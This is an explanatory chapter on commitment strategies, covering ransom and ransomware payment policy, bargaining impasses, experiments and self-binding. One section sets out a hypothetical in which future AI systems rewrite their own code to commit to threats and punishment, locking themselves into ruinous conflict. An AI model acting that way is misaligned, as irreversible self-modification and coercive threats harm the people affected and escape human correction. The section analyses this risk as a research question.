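A government that refuses to pay ransoms is in much the same position as the chain store. Refusing may lead to a hostage's death, and the benefit is in deterring later kidnappings. The usual argument for refusing every time assumes that kidnappers know about the policy, want payment, and expect the government to hold firm. If all of this is true, they can expect only trouble and no ransom from a kidnapping.

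Suppose a ransom is worth 10 to the kidnappers, and the effort and risk of a kidnapping amount to a loss of 2. If the ransom is their only motive, they will stop kidnapping once they think the chance of payment is below one in five.

Kidnappers may not know enough to choose victims whose governments pay. If they seize whichever foreigner they can find, their incentive depends on the average ransom. Suppose one foreigner in ten comes from a country that never pays, and the other nine come from countries that always do. The average ransom is then 90% of what the paying countries pay, and kidnapping is still profitable. Governments also have good reason to hide their payments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom* says that European governments all deny paying, despite plenty of evidence that they do. These denials can't do much for a government's reputation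 with kidnappers, who know whether they received the money.

Kidnappers may also want something other than payment, such as publicity. If publicity is worth 1 to them, they stop only when the chance of payment falls below one in ten. If it is worth more than 2, they gain from a kidnapping even when the government never pays.

The general American policy began as President Nixon's answer to a question about one crisis. In 1973 Palestinian gunmen took diplomats hostage in Khartoum, and a reporter asked Nixon about their demands. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts that he said the United States would not give in to blackmail, that the gunmen heard this on the news, and that a few hours later they murdered two Americans and a Belgian. A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later political kidnappings.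 Terrorists gained publicity and threw governments into crisis even when nobody met their demands.

In *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988), Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler questioned whether governments would keep to a policy of not giving in. Before any kidnapping, a government may sincerely want to refuse. Once kidnappers have hostages, it has to weigh the harm of losing them against the harm of giving in, including the damage to its reputation. Suppose it rates the harm of giving in at 30. It will refuse if it rates the harm of losing the hostages at 20, but give in if it rates that harm at 50, as it might if they were schoolchildren or senior officials.

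Kidnappers who understand this may take the risk. If one captive in four is important enough to make the government pay, a kidnapping brings in 2.5 on average and costs 2. The government can then refuse three times out of four, as it said it would, and still deter nobody. The incumbent in the chain store game avoids this problem because a price war costs it the same in every town, so it never meets a rival too expensive to fight for the sake of its reputation.

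American governments have repeatedly given in to hostage-takers. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews that pirates from Algiers had captured in the 1790s. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded money too, and pirates took another 700 Americans over the next twenty years. In 1985 President Reagan declared that America would never make concessions to terrorists, but his administration soon sold weapons to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon.

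### Whether refusing reduces kidnapping

The most direct comparison is between citizens of countries that pay ransoms and citizens of countries that refuse. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a think tank report, counted Western hostages since 2001. It found 225 from the United States and 137 from the United Kingdom, which are both known for refusing to pay, as well as 148 from Italy and 143 from France. The report found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

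Raw counts can't show whether kidnappers avoid Americans. The United States has about five times as many people as France or Italy and had many more soldiers, contractors and aid workers in Iraq, so its total could be the highest even if kidnappers avoided Americans. A better measure would be kidnappings per citizen at risk, but nobody has a good count of how many people from each country were within a kidnapper's reach. The Council on Foreign Relations piece says kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but it describes the evidence as largely anecdotal.

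Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked at changes over time instead. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, then modeled the number of kidnappings in each group, allowing the average rate to change at dates estimated from the data. They found that in 2001–2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings than would otherwise have occurred, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period of 1978–2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

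This is the strongest evidence for refusing, but its weakness is that governments didn't make concessions at random. A militant group that gains territory can hold captives for longer, which may both win it more concessions and make further kidnappings easier. The model's estimate of the effect of concessions would then include some of the effect of the group's strength.

The two findings can also both be true. If kidnappers can't choose their victims by nationality, a French ransom encourages kidnapping in general and puts Americans at greater risk too. Comparing nationalities would then show no difference, even though paying causes more kidnappings. A country that refuses to pay would then suffer all the harm of refusing but get only part of the benefit.

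RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* looks at 45 years of kidnappings to see whether the American policy deters them. It notes that earlier research found little empirical evidence of a deterrent effect. More recent research also casts doubt on such an effect, although one study concluded that American ransom payments would have led to more kidnappings.

The policy's good reputation may come partly from other changes around the same time. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* points out that kidnappings in Latin America declined after governments destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. Embassy takeovers became rarer as embassies became heavily fortified, but governments were also becoming less willing to meet demands during that time. People who saw the decline concluded that refusing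 to meet demands had worked.

The harm from refusing is easier to see. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that eight in ten European Union hostages of jihadist groups went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Some of the numbers are small. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates kidnapped 130 Westerners, but only eight were American, and two of those eight went free. Some of the gap may also reflect the groups' particular hatred of the United States and Britain, but refusing to pay very likely contributed to it.

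So the argument for never paying is weaker than its supporters tend to claim, but the evidence doesn't show that paying is harmless. Ransoms probably encourage kidnapping to some extent, but it seems rather less likely that one country can protect its own citizens by refusing alone.

### Freezing a family's money

A government that declares it will refuse to pay ransom still has the money and could hand it over, so only its resolve and its concern for reputation hold it to the policy. In 1991 Italy tried to stop private families from paying by removing the option. A new law required courts to freeze the assets of anyone kidnapped for ransom and of close relatives in the same household. It also banned insurance against ransom demands.

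In principle this was a much stronger commitment. A father whose bank account is frozen can truthfully tell the kidnappers that he can't pay, and no appeal to his feelings will change that. The kidnappers could also read about the law in the newspapers. But the family might borrow from friends, and the law gave them a reason to hide the kidnapping from the police, since they could then avoid the freeze. The law also let magistrates authorise a ransom payment as part of a police operation, so kidnappers could still hope for some money.

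Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the law freezing the assets of victims' families, which people often cite as a success. The annual number of kidnappings had fallen by more than half from its 1977 peak of about 75 well before the law passed. Better policing and more profitable opportunities for organised crime, such as drugs, could explain much of the decline. A fair test would compare Italy with a similar country that had the same trend but no freeze, and there is no obvious candidate.

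### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for it. Refusing to pay seems to work better as a policy against ransomware than against political kidnapping, because ransomware attackers mostly want money. They should have little interest in a hospital that can't pay.

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will cover hospitals, schools, councils, and operators of power stations and transport hubs. The ban wasn't yet law when it was announced, but the government plans to include it in a National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and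 Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable.

The plan had taken almost two years to get that far. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) describes a consultation that began in January 2025, in which 72% of survey respondents supported a targeted ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't represent the public or the affected organisations. Government departments already had instructions not to pay ransoms with taxpayers' money. The ban seemed to have stalled during 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws.

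The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind. North Carolina (in 2021) and Florida (in 2022) had already barred state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware demands, but those laws don't cover private infrastructure companies. In 2024, Australia required larger businesses to report payments but didn't forbid them.

Companies outside the British ban will still be free to pay, within the limits of sanctions law. The government had earlier proposed making them notify officials first, so that officials could block some payments. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the December announcement didn't mention this. Medium and large organisations will instead have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, and will disclose any payment only after making it.

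A partial ban gives attackers a reason to switch to victims the ban doesn't cover. Several respondents to the consultation worried about this, as did a security company executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. This shift would protect hospitals at the expense of private firms, which the government might accept, but it would do little to make the country as a whole a less attractive target.

Attackers may not choose their victims carefully enough to respond even that much. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a London defence think tank, with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Some of them doubted that a ban would reduce attacks much, since most attackers are opportunistic and British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total. The article also cites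 figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, showing that fewer than 30% of victims worldwide paid in 2025, the lowest share on record. Suppose the true share was 28% and Britain had 5% of all victims. If every British victim stopped paying, the worldwide share would fall only to 26.6%, a change that a gang attacking whatever it can get into would barely notice.

Criminals still collected around $820 million that year, so a low payment rate hasn't ended the business. An automated attack can be cheap enough to be worth making even if most victims refuse to pay.

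The ban also has to deter payment when refusing would cost a victim far more than the ransom. Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reports that organisations that pay anyway will face sanctions including fines, though the official announcement didn't explain how enforcement would work. Suppose a hospital would lose £20 million by refusing and the ransom is £2 million. Any fine below £18 million leaves the hospital better off paying, just as a small penalty left the incumbent better off sharing the market. A larger fine might deter payment, but ministers would have to impose it on a hospital that had paid to get its patients' records back. Several respondents to the consultation asked for exemptions for schools and hospitals in extreme cases, but attackers would learn from such an exemption how much damage they have to do before a victim may pay.

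For the ban to deter attackers, they also need to know who is barred from paying. Martin reports that the government will tell infrastructure companies privately if the ban covers them but won't publish a full list, for security reasons. A spokesperson didn't answer when he asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which companies it covers. Hospitals and councils are easy to recognise, but a private company that supplies part of the electricity network may be covered without any outsider knowing. It could tell an attacker that the law forbids it to pay, but a company that isn't covered could make the same claim to avoid paying.

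## When both sides commit

In the earlier example of a house sale, the buyer and the seller would both gain from any price between $16,000 and $20,000. If they haggle by post, an offer binds its writer once he signs it, but the other person doesn't learn of it until it arrives. Schelling points out that by then the other may have signed an offer too. Suppose the buyer has bound himself to pay no more than $16,500, and the seller has bound himself to take no less than $19,500. Each would gain $500 by accepting the other's price, but neither can, so there is no sale, an outcome theorists call an impasse.

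Governments have got into the same trouble over land. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes the Ohio River valley in the 1750s, where the French and the British sent expeditions and built forts to strengthen their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed after local decisions that nobody had foreseen, and then neither side could back down. Chinese and Indian forces pushed into disputed frontier regions in a similar way before the war of 1962. Baliga and Sjöström add that the two sides can't negotiate a ban on such tactics, because the tactics are part of how they negotiate.

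### Why bargainers risk an impasse

Each side can foresee that the other may commit. Whether it should risk committing anyway depends on how reliable commitments are and on what each side knows about how much the other would lose by backing down.

In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers announce their demands, and each then learns how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford assumed that this loss is private information, so neither bargainer can tell whether the other is really committed.

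Suppose two bargainers are dividing 100. Each would normally ask for 50, but one considers holding out for 70. If the other has a low cost of backing down, she settles for 30. If her cost is high, she holds out for 50 and both get nothing. If the probability that her cost is high is *h*, asking for 70 earns 70(1 − *h*) on average, which is more than 50 when *h* is below 2/7. Bargainers are therefore most tempted to ask for too much when the other side is probably not committed. Crawford showed that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. If high costs are likely, there is typically an equilibrium without that risk, since asking for too much would probably fail.

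Abhinay Muthoo's models from the 1990s remove the uncertainty by assuming that both bargainers know exactly how much each would lose by backing down. The bargainers then reach an efficient agreement, and according to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of this research, commitment typically affects only how much each side gets.

For example, suppose A loses 2 for every unit he gives up from his stated demand, and B loses 1. If their demands add up to more than 100, they settle on the division that maximises the product of their net payoffs (the Nash bargaining solution). If A loses *k*ₐ and B loses *k*ᵦ for each unit given up, A's equilibrium demand is 100(1 + *k*ₐ)/(2 + *k*ₐ + *k*ᵦ). Here A demands 60 and B demands 40. If A demanded 70 instead, they would settle on about 63 for him, but he would lose about 13 for giving up the other 7, which would leave him with 50. In equilibrium, A gets the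 larger share because he would lose more per unit by retreating, and neither player retreats.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2008. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) identify two assumptions behind it. Bargainers can try to commit only before the negotiations, and an attempt may fail. In a simplified version, two people divide 100. Each can either wait or try to commit to taking everything. Trying reduces a player's payoff by 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. If only one player is committed, that player gets the full 100. If neither is committed, they split it equally, and if both are, neither gets any of it. The table shows a player's average payoff.

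| | The other waits | The other tries to commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player waits** | 50 | 10 |
| **Player tries to commit** | 89 | 17 |

Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. Each then gets 17 on average, instead of the 50 they would get if both waited. Both attempts succeed 64% of the time, which leads to an impasse. In general, if attempts succeed with probability *q* and reduce payoffs so little that both players still try, the chance of an impasse is *q*².

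The players could avoid this if attempts to commit never failed. A player who expected the other to commit would then wait, because a second attempt would cost 1 and gain nothing. This gives two peaceful equilibria, in each of which one player takes everything. (In a third equilibrium both choose at random, and with these numbers they reach an impasse 96% of the time.) If attempts can fail, however, one player's might succeed while the other's fails. Trying to commit against someone who is also trying is then worthwhile as long as it costs less than 50*q*(1 − *q*), which is 8 when *q* is 0.8 and zero when *q* is 1.

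Baliga and Sjöström also consider players who know only their own cost of attempting a commitment. Players with low costs then commit and the others don't, so there is still some chance of war.

With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses players who declare that they will reject anything below a certain share, where each declaration binds only with some probability. It shows that there is always an inefficient equilibrium if agreement must be unanimous. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the other players can leave out anyone who asks for too much.

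### Waiting for the other side to give in

An impasse may also be temporary. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that wear off at random times. Negotiators begin by committing to incompatible offers and reach agreement once one commitment wears off. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), explain this kind of delay without assuming a commitment device. In their model, each bargainer may be a stubborn type who insists on a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be stubborn, as the incumbent did in the chain store game, but here the opponent can pretend too. This leads to a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer from the delay while each waits for the other to give in.

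Let *α*ₐ and *α*ᵦ be the shares that A and B demand, which add up to more than 1. Let *r*ᵦ be the rate at which delay reduces the value of an agreement to B. If B gives in, she gets 1 − *α*ₐ, so waiting costs her *r*ᵦ(1 − *α*ₐ) per unit of time. If A gives in first, she gains *α*ₐ + *α*ᵦ − 1 compared with giving in herself. An ordinary B is willing to keep waiting, without being certain to do so, only if these balance. A must therefore give in at the rate

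*λ*ₐ = *r*ᵦ(1 − *α*ₐ) / (*α*ₐ + *α*ᵦ − 1),

and B's rate follows by swapping the letters. The longer A holds out, the more likely it seems that he is stubborn. Once both sides are sure that they face a stubborn opponent, no ordinary bargainer is still holding out.

Suppose a union and a company are dividing 100 during a strike that reduces the value of an agreement by 10% a day. The union demands 60 and the company demands 70, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is stubborn. Under the formula, the union gives in at a rate of 13.3% a day and the company at 10% a day. At those rates, the union would need about 22 days to convince the company that it was stubborn, while the company would need 30 days to convince the union.

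In equilibrium both have to reach that point together, so the company must catch up by giving in at the start with a probability of 53%. If it doesn't give in then, the union's estimate of the chance that it is stubborn rises from 5% to almost 11%, and the strike may go on for 22 days. An ordinary union can expect about 46 and an ordinary company 40, so they lose about 14 between them to delay and to the risk of facing a stubborn opponent.

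The company is in the weaker position because it asked for more. The union would get only 30 by giving in, so it loses little by waiting, and even a small chance that the company will soon give in is enough to keep it waiting. But when the company is that unlikely to give in, holding out is only weak evidence that it is stubborn. The disadvantage grows as stubborn types become rarer. If each side initially sees a 0.01% chance that the other is stubborn, instead of 5%, the company gives in immediately with a probability of 90%.

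Abreu and Gul also let ordinary bargainers choose which stubborn type to imitate. As the chance that a bargainer is stubborn shrinks towards zero, delay disappears and A's share approaches *r*ᵦ/(*r*ₐ + *r*ᵦ). Equally patient bargainers split the gains evenly, while one twice as impatient as the other gets a third.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a 2015 experiment that introduced stubborn players with fixed demands. As predicted, ordinary participants imitated those demands. Some others opened with demands compatible with those of the stubborn players, in effect giving in from the start. But participants made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people profit from a reputation for stubbornness than to the formula for how quickly they give in.

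### What happened when both players could commit

Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, in which pairs divided 12 euros, also tested two-sided commitment. As before, an impasse paid 2 euros to the proposer and nothing to the responder. The 288 participants, students in Jena, Germany, played 16 rounds in fixed roles and never met the same opponent twice. A third of them played an ordinary ultimatum game, and a third played a version in which only the responder could commit. The rest played a version in which both players committed at the same time, saw each other's commitments, and then played the ultimatum game. Nobody could undo a commitment.

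A self-interested proposer has no reason to commit in this game. If he waits, he can see what the responder has committed to, offer her exactly that and keep the rest, whereas if he commits, his demand may clash with hers. Since he should wait, she should commit to 10 whether or not he can commit.

No responder committed to 10 euros, whereas in the ordinary ultimatum game seven proposers asked for at least that much a total of 39 times. When only responders could commit, experienced responders made about 80% of their commitments at 5 or 6 euros. When both players could commit, responders' commitments were about 0.34 euros lower on average. Proposers were predicted to wait but didn't, and by the last rounds almost everyone in both roles was committing to 5 or 6 euros.

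| | Only the responder can commit | Both can commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Responder's predicted commitment** | 10 | 10 |
| **Most common commitments in late rounds** | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| **Responder's gain over the ultimatum game, last round** | 2.31 euros | 2.42 euros |
| **Increase in the chance of agreement, last round** | 21 points | 26 points |

The gains in the table are regression estimates. Over all rounds, responders earned about 1.24 euros more in the commitment games than in the ultimatum game. When only responders could commit, the two roles earned about the same, and when both could, proposers earned 0.35 euros more on average. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders out-earned proposers in the one-sided game, but their comparison of payoffs found no significant difference.

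By the last round, proposers earned about as much in the commitment games as in the ultimatum game. The responders' gain must therefore have come largely from agreements that pairs would not otherwise have reached. Agreement became more common over time in both commitment games but not in the ultimatum game, and the late rounds of the commitment games were almost fully efficient.

This result doesn't refute theories that predict impasses when both sides commit, because the experiment left out the features that cause impasses in those theories. Commitments always succeeded, so neither player could gamble on the other's commitment failing. Players also had an obvious division to aim for and several rounds in which to learn that others were aiming for it. A proposer who is almost certain that the responder will commit to 6 loses very little by committing to 6 himself.

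It is harder to explain why responders asked for so little when they alone could commit. If the reason were a general dislike of unequal outcomes, proposers in the ultimatum game should have asked for just as little, but they asked for more. Chlaß and Miettinen also considered a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. This model can explain the one-sided game but not the two-sided one, where it wrongly predicts that proposers will commit to less than responders.

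They find reciprocity more promising. In their model, players who have lost the chance of an equal share will pay to hurt whoever took it away. Suppose they will give up as much as two thirds of a euro to reduce the other's payoff by one euro. A responder who commits to *c*, where *c* is above 6, leaves the proposer with 12 − *c*. He prefers an impasse if 2 is more than 12 − *c* − (2/3)*c*, which it always is in this range. She therefore has no reason to ask for more than half. The result is different in the ultimatum game because an impasse pays the responder nothing. She accepts an offer of *x* if *x* − (2/3)(12 − *x*) is at least −(2/3) × 2, which means any offer of 4 or more. Proposers' actual offers were close to 4.

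Their other explanation is that players care about equal opportunity. A proposer in the ultimatum game can choose among a dozen divisions, while the responder can only accept or reject, so players may feel that the responder deserves compensation. A moderate commitment reduces the proposer's range of choices and so makes the game fairer. Chlaß and Miettinen gave participants a test of moral reasoning and found that responders who relied more on arguments about equal rights insisted on higher offers in the ultimatum game. But proposers who reasoned this way also demanded more for themselves, at least at first, which fits this explanation poorly.

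Chen and colleagues also let both sides commit in their 2024 experiment, where responders set their own penalties for backing down. They varied whether responders found out about the proposer's commitment before making their own. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, responders behaved the same either way, so they don't seem to have worried about a clash. In the Jena experiment, responders asked for slightly less when proposers could commit as well. Penalties may explain the difference, because a responder who has set a small penalty can still back down after a clash, while the responders in Jena could not.

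### Racing to commit first

People in a laboratory commit when the experimenter tells them to. If they could choose when to commit, each would want to do it before learning what the other had done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could lead future AI systems into disastrous conflicts.

His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the situation arose. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat unless they have enough reputation at stake. An agent that commits first can therefore control those that learn of its commitment before making their own. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. An agent that thinks for longer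 may discover another's commitment and feel compelled to give in to it, so each has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little. If two agents commit without knowing about each other, both may be bound to carry out threats that ruin them.

In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences (hypothetical AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's) each think about game theory for a little while and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Years later they meet and find that they are bound to fight.

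The two standards can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A's benefit rises in proportion to his share, while B's rises with the square root of hers. The Nash solution gives A 66.7, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 38.2. If A sincerely claims his Nash share and B sincerely claims her Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their claims add up to 104.9.

One objection is that people rarely threaten each other in this way, and costly fights are fairly uncommon. Kokotajlo answers that a machine can make a lasting commitment by changing its own code, and that it may be harder to retaliate against than a person. It may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't believe other powerful agents will bully it for showing weakness. But he says he holds his claims weakly and isn't sure the problem is serious.

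### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

A common reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't reward anybody for committing first. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other then earns less than $5 on average, so it would do better to ask for $5. If the other demands $9, the first accepts slightly less than five times in nine. This also limits the damage from honest disagreement about what is fair, since a demand of $6 causes an impasse only about one time in six.

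DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this the Fair Policy and doubts that it solves the whole problem. The policy works if nearly every agent adopts it, but agents with different histories may reason differently about bargaining, and they may face important negotiations before they become very capable. It also works if the other agent chooses its demand in response to the policy. But an agent that follows the policy refuses to adjust to the other's demands so that nobody can exploit it, and the other agent may have reasoned the same way and committed to a large demand.

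If both sides refuse to let the other's demands affect their own, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. DiGiovanni makes this point about "updateless" agents, which follow the plan they would have chosen before learning anything about their opponent. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver should go straight if he thinks the other is less than 10% likely to do so. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5% will both go straight and crash. Each reasons correctly from a wrong belief about the other, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that two agents will start with accurate beliefs about each other.

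Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that agents with different ideas of fairness could avoid a fight by making a series of concessions. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair and then offers outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. They eventually meet at an agreement that wastes some value but is better than conflict. Neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness, because that would only lead to a worse agreement.

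DiGiovanni objects that one side may refuse to take part in a safe procedure. An agent that expects its opponent to back down anyway may worry that the procedure would encourage the opponent to ask for more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which may be difficult. DiGiovanni thinks the usual arguments are too confident, but he still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one.

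*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) disputes that agents must hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at what the other has committed to, so it can avoid looking and take its time. Both agents could then commit to claiming about half of what they are dividing, with a punishment that grows as their claims overlap more. In the paper's example, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what remains after its own claim, plus another 0.5 for every 1 by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51 out of 100, they end up with 47 each. By the same rule, they would get 20 each if both claimed 60, and nothing if both claimed two thirds or more.

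*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* may have a fatal flaw, which its author reported within days. An agent might do better by adding an exception under which it yields to a stubborn opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. Yielding then doesn't encourage the opponent's stubbornness, because the exception played no part in its decision. But if agents reason this way, early stubbornness becomes advantageous again and the race may resume. The author still thought that the punishment rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

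### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal is a shared system that records commitments but makes them binding only after a fixed delay, so that players can see a conflict coming and withdraw. Each player submits a sealed final decision, which the system opens after the delay. The player whose commitment becomes binding later may make their decision depend on the earlier player's, but not the other way round.

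Suppose Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob does the same, before noticing her commitment. During the one-minute delay, Bob can submit the decision "I withdraw if Alice doesn't." If Alice keeps her commitment, the system cancels Bob's, and he swerves. An additional rule lets them bargain. Bob could offer to stop his car and pay Alice a small sum if she also stops, and Alice could withdraw on the condition that he keeps this promise. Both might prefer that to the result of their hurried first commitments.

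The rules favor whoever registers first, so the players still race to register, but losing the race no longer has to mean a crash. However, Bob doesn't have to submit a conditional decision. He may insist on driving straight if he thinks Alice will lose her nerve, or if he wants later opponents to think he is ruthless. The sealed decisions could also fail. If Bob gives his to an agent known for carrying out instructions, and announces the instructions, Alice may treat his decision as final before the minute is up.

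The biggest difficulty is getting everyone to use the system. A player who can make an equally believable commitment elsewhere without delay can still act first. The system could penalise outside commitments, but imposing a penalty burdens whoever imposes it, so each participant would rather leave that to somebody else. The system would probably be easier to set up before anyone knows who can commit fastest, since that player has the most to lose from a delay.

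## Binding your own later self

So far, players have made commitments to influence somebody else. People also make them to influence their own later actions, if they expect their preferences to change. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he asks to be let go. When he hears the song, he asks to be released, and two of the men tie him tighter.

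The philosopher Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses tied to the mast the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster's Ulysses isn't fully rational, since a fully rational man could listen to the song and sail on, but he knows his weakness and plans around it. Elster counts something as binding oneself only if it sets off a process in the outside world, as Ulysses does by having his crew tie him up, so a firm decision to resist the song would not qualify.

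The economist Robert Strotz described the general problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He showed that unless people discount the future at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will generally look wrong to them later, even if nothing unexpected happens. People who don't notice this keep making plans and dropping them, while those who do can either precommit or settle for the best plan they will actually carry out. Strotz called the second option consistent planning, and it applies the backward reasoning of the entry game to one person.

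### A task that looks worse on the day

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a task takes a woman 6 units of effort on the day she does it and brings her 8 units of benefit the day after, and she weights everything in the future by one half. The day before, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so the task is worth (8 − 6)/2 = 1 to her, and she plans to do it. On the day itself, the effort counts in full, so the task is worth 8/2 − 6 = −2, and she skips it, although she has learned nothing new.

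With a constant discount rate this wouldn't happen. If each day of delay reduced the weight by a tenth, the task would be worth 1.08 the day before and 1.20 on the day, and she would keep to her plan.

A penalty for skipping can restore the plan. The penalty must exceed 2 if she pays it immediately, or 4 if she pays it the next day, because she also discounts the delayed penalty by half.

### What changes when the opponent is yourself

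A penalty below the threshold is still just a loss, as it was for the incumbent, and a third party who can be persuaded to relent is still a weak enforcer. But the later self remembers making the commitment, so visibility is rarely a problem and bluffing is very difficult.

If an opponent believes a threat and gives way, the threatener never has to carry it out. A person who wants to stop smoking needs more than a believable commitment. It has to make smoking harder or more expensive at the moment of temptation, when the later self has the wallet and the keys and knows the loopholes. Renegotiation is also easier. The house seller had to find the third party and buy him off, but a friend who is holding someone's cigarettes hears only from the person who wants them back, because the earlier self is no longer there to object. Ulysses avoided this problem by using a crew who couldn't hear him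 ask to be released.

It is also less clear which self ought to win. Nobody expected the incumbent to consider its rival's interests, but the later self is the same person as the earlier one and may have a good reason to change the plan, such as illness.

### One lapse as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and later work, explained how people sometimes keep to a plan without external constraints. They adopt a personal rule, such as never drinking before dinner, and treat each choice as a precedent. Someone who breaks the rule today has reason to expect to break it tomorrow, so a single drink puts the whole series of future choices at risk.

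Suppose the task from the previous example comes up every day, and the woman believes that she will keep doing it if she does it today and will never do it if she skips it. Doing it today is worth −2 to her, but doing it on each later occasion is worth 1. If there are three or more later occasions, she does better to keep the rule.

Like the chain store's threat, the rule unravels if she knows which occasion is the last. If each occasion is followed by another with probability *c*, the rule can survive when *c* exceeds two thirds, because she then always expects more than two more occasions.

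Ainslie compared a person's successive selves to players in a repeated game, each of whom cooperates only while expecting the later ones to do so. Exceptions threaten this cooperation. A person may decide that a drink at lunch sets no precedent because today is a birthday, and someone who wants a drink will easily find similar excuses. Management used the same kind of specious reasoning on the union, but here one person argues both sides. Rules with an obvious boundary are easier to defend, which may be why many alcoholics find it easier to give up drinking than to drink moderately. Ainslie also pointed out that personal rules can make people rigid, and that someone who treats a single lapse as so important may give up altogether after one.

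### Deadlines that people set for themselves

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2001), Ariely and Wertenbroch let 28 students choose their own deadlines for three papers. Each day of lateness took 1% off the grade, and handing a paper in early brought no benefit. The instructor encouraged the students to submit everything on the last day of class. Only eight chose that day for all three papers.

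In a second course, the section that chose its own deadlines averaged about 86 on the papers, and the section with fixed, evenly spaced deadlines averaged about 89. Ariely and Wertenbroch then paid 60 people to find errors in three nonsense texts over three weeks, at 10 cents an error, less $1 for each day late. People with evenly spaced deadlines found 136 errors on average, those who set their own found 104, and those with a single deadline at the end found 70. The researchers concluded that people know they procrastinate and that binding themselves helps, though not as much as a good outside schedule.

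In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and twice the pay. About 90% of those who could set their own deadlines did so, and they spaced them out much as the original participants had. But deadlines, whether self-set or imposed, had no detectable effect on errors found, lateness or earnings. A nearly identical run with 120 people the year before gave the same result. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, published the replication in 2026.

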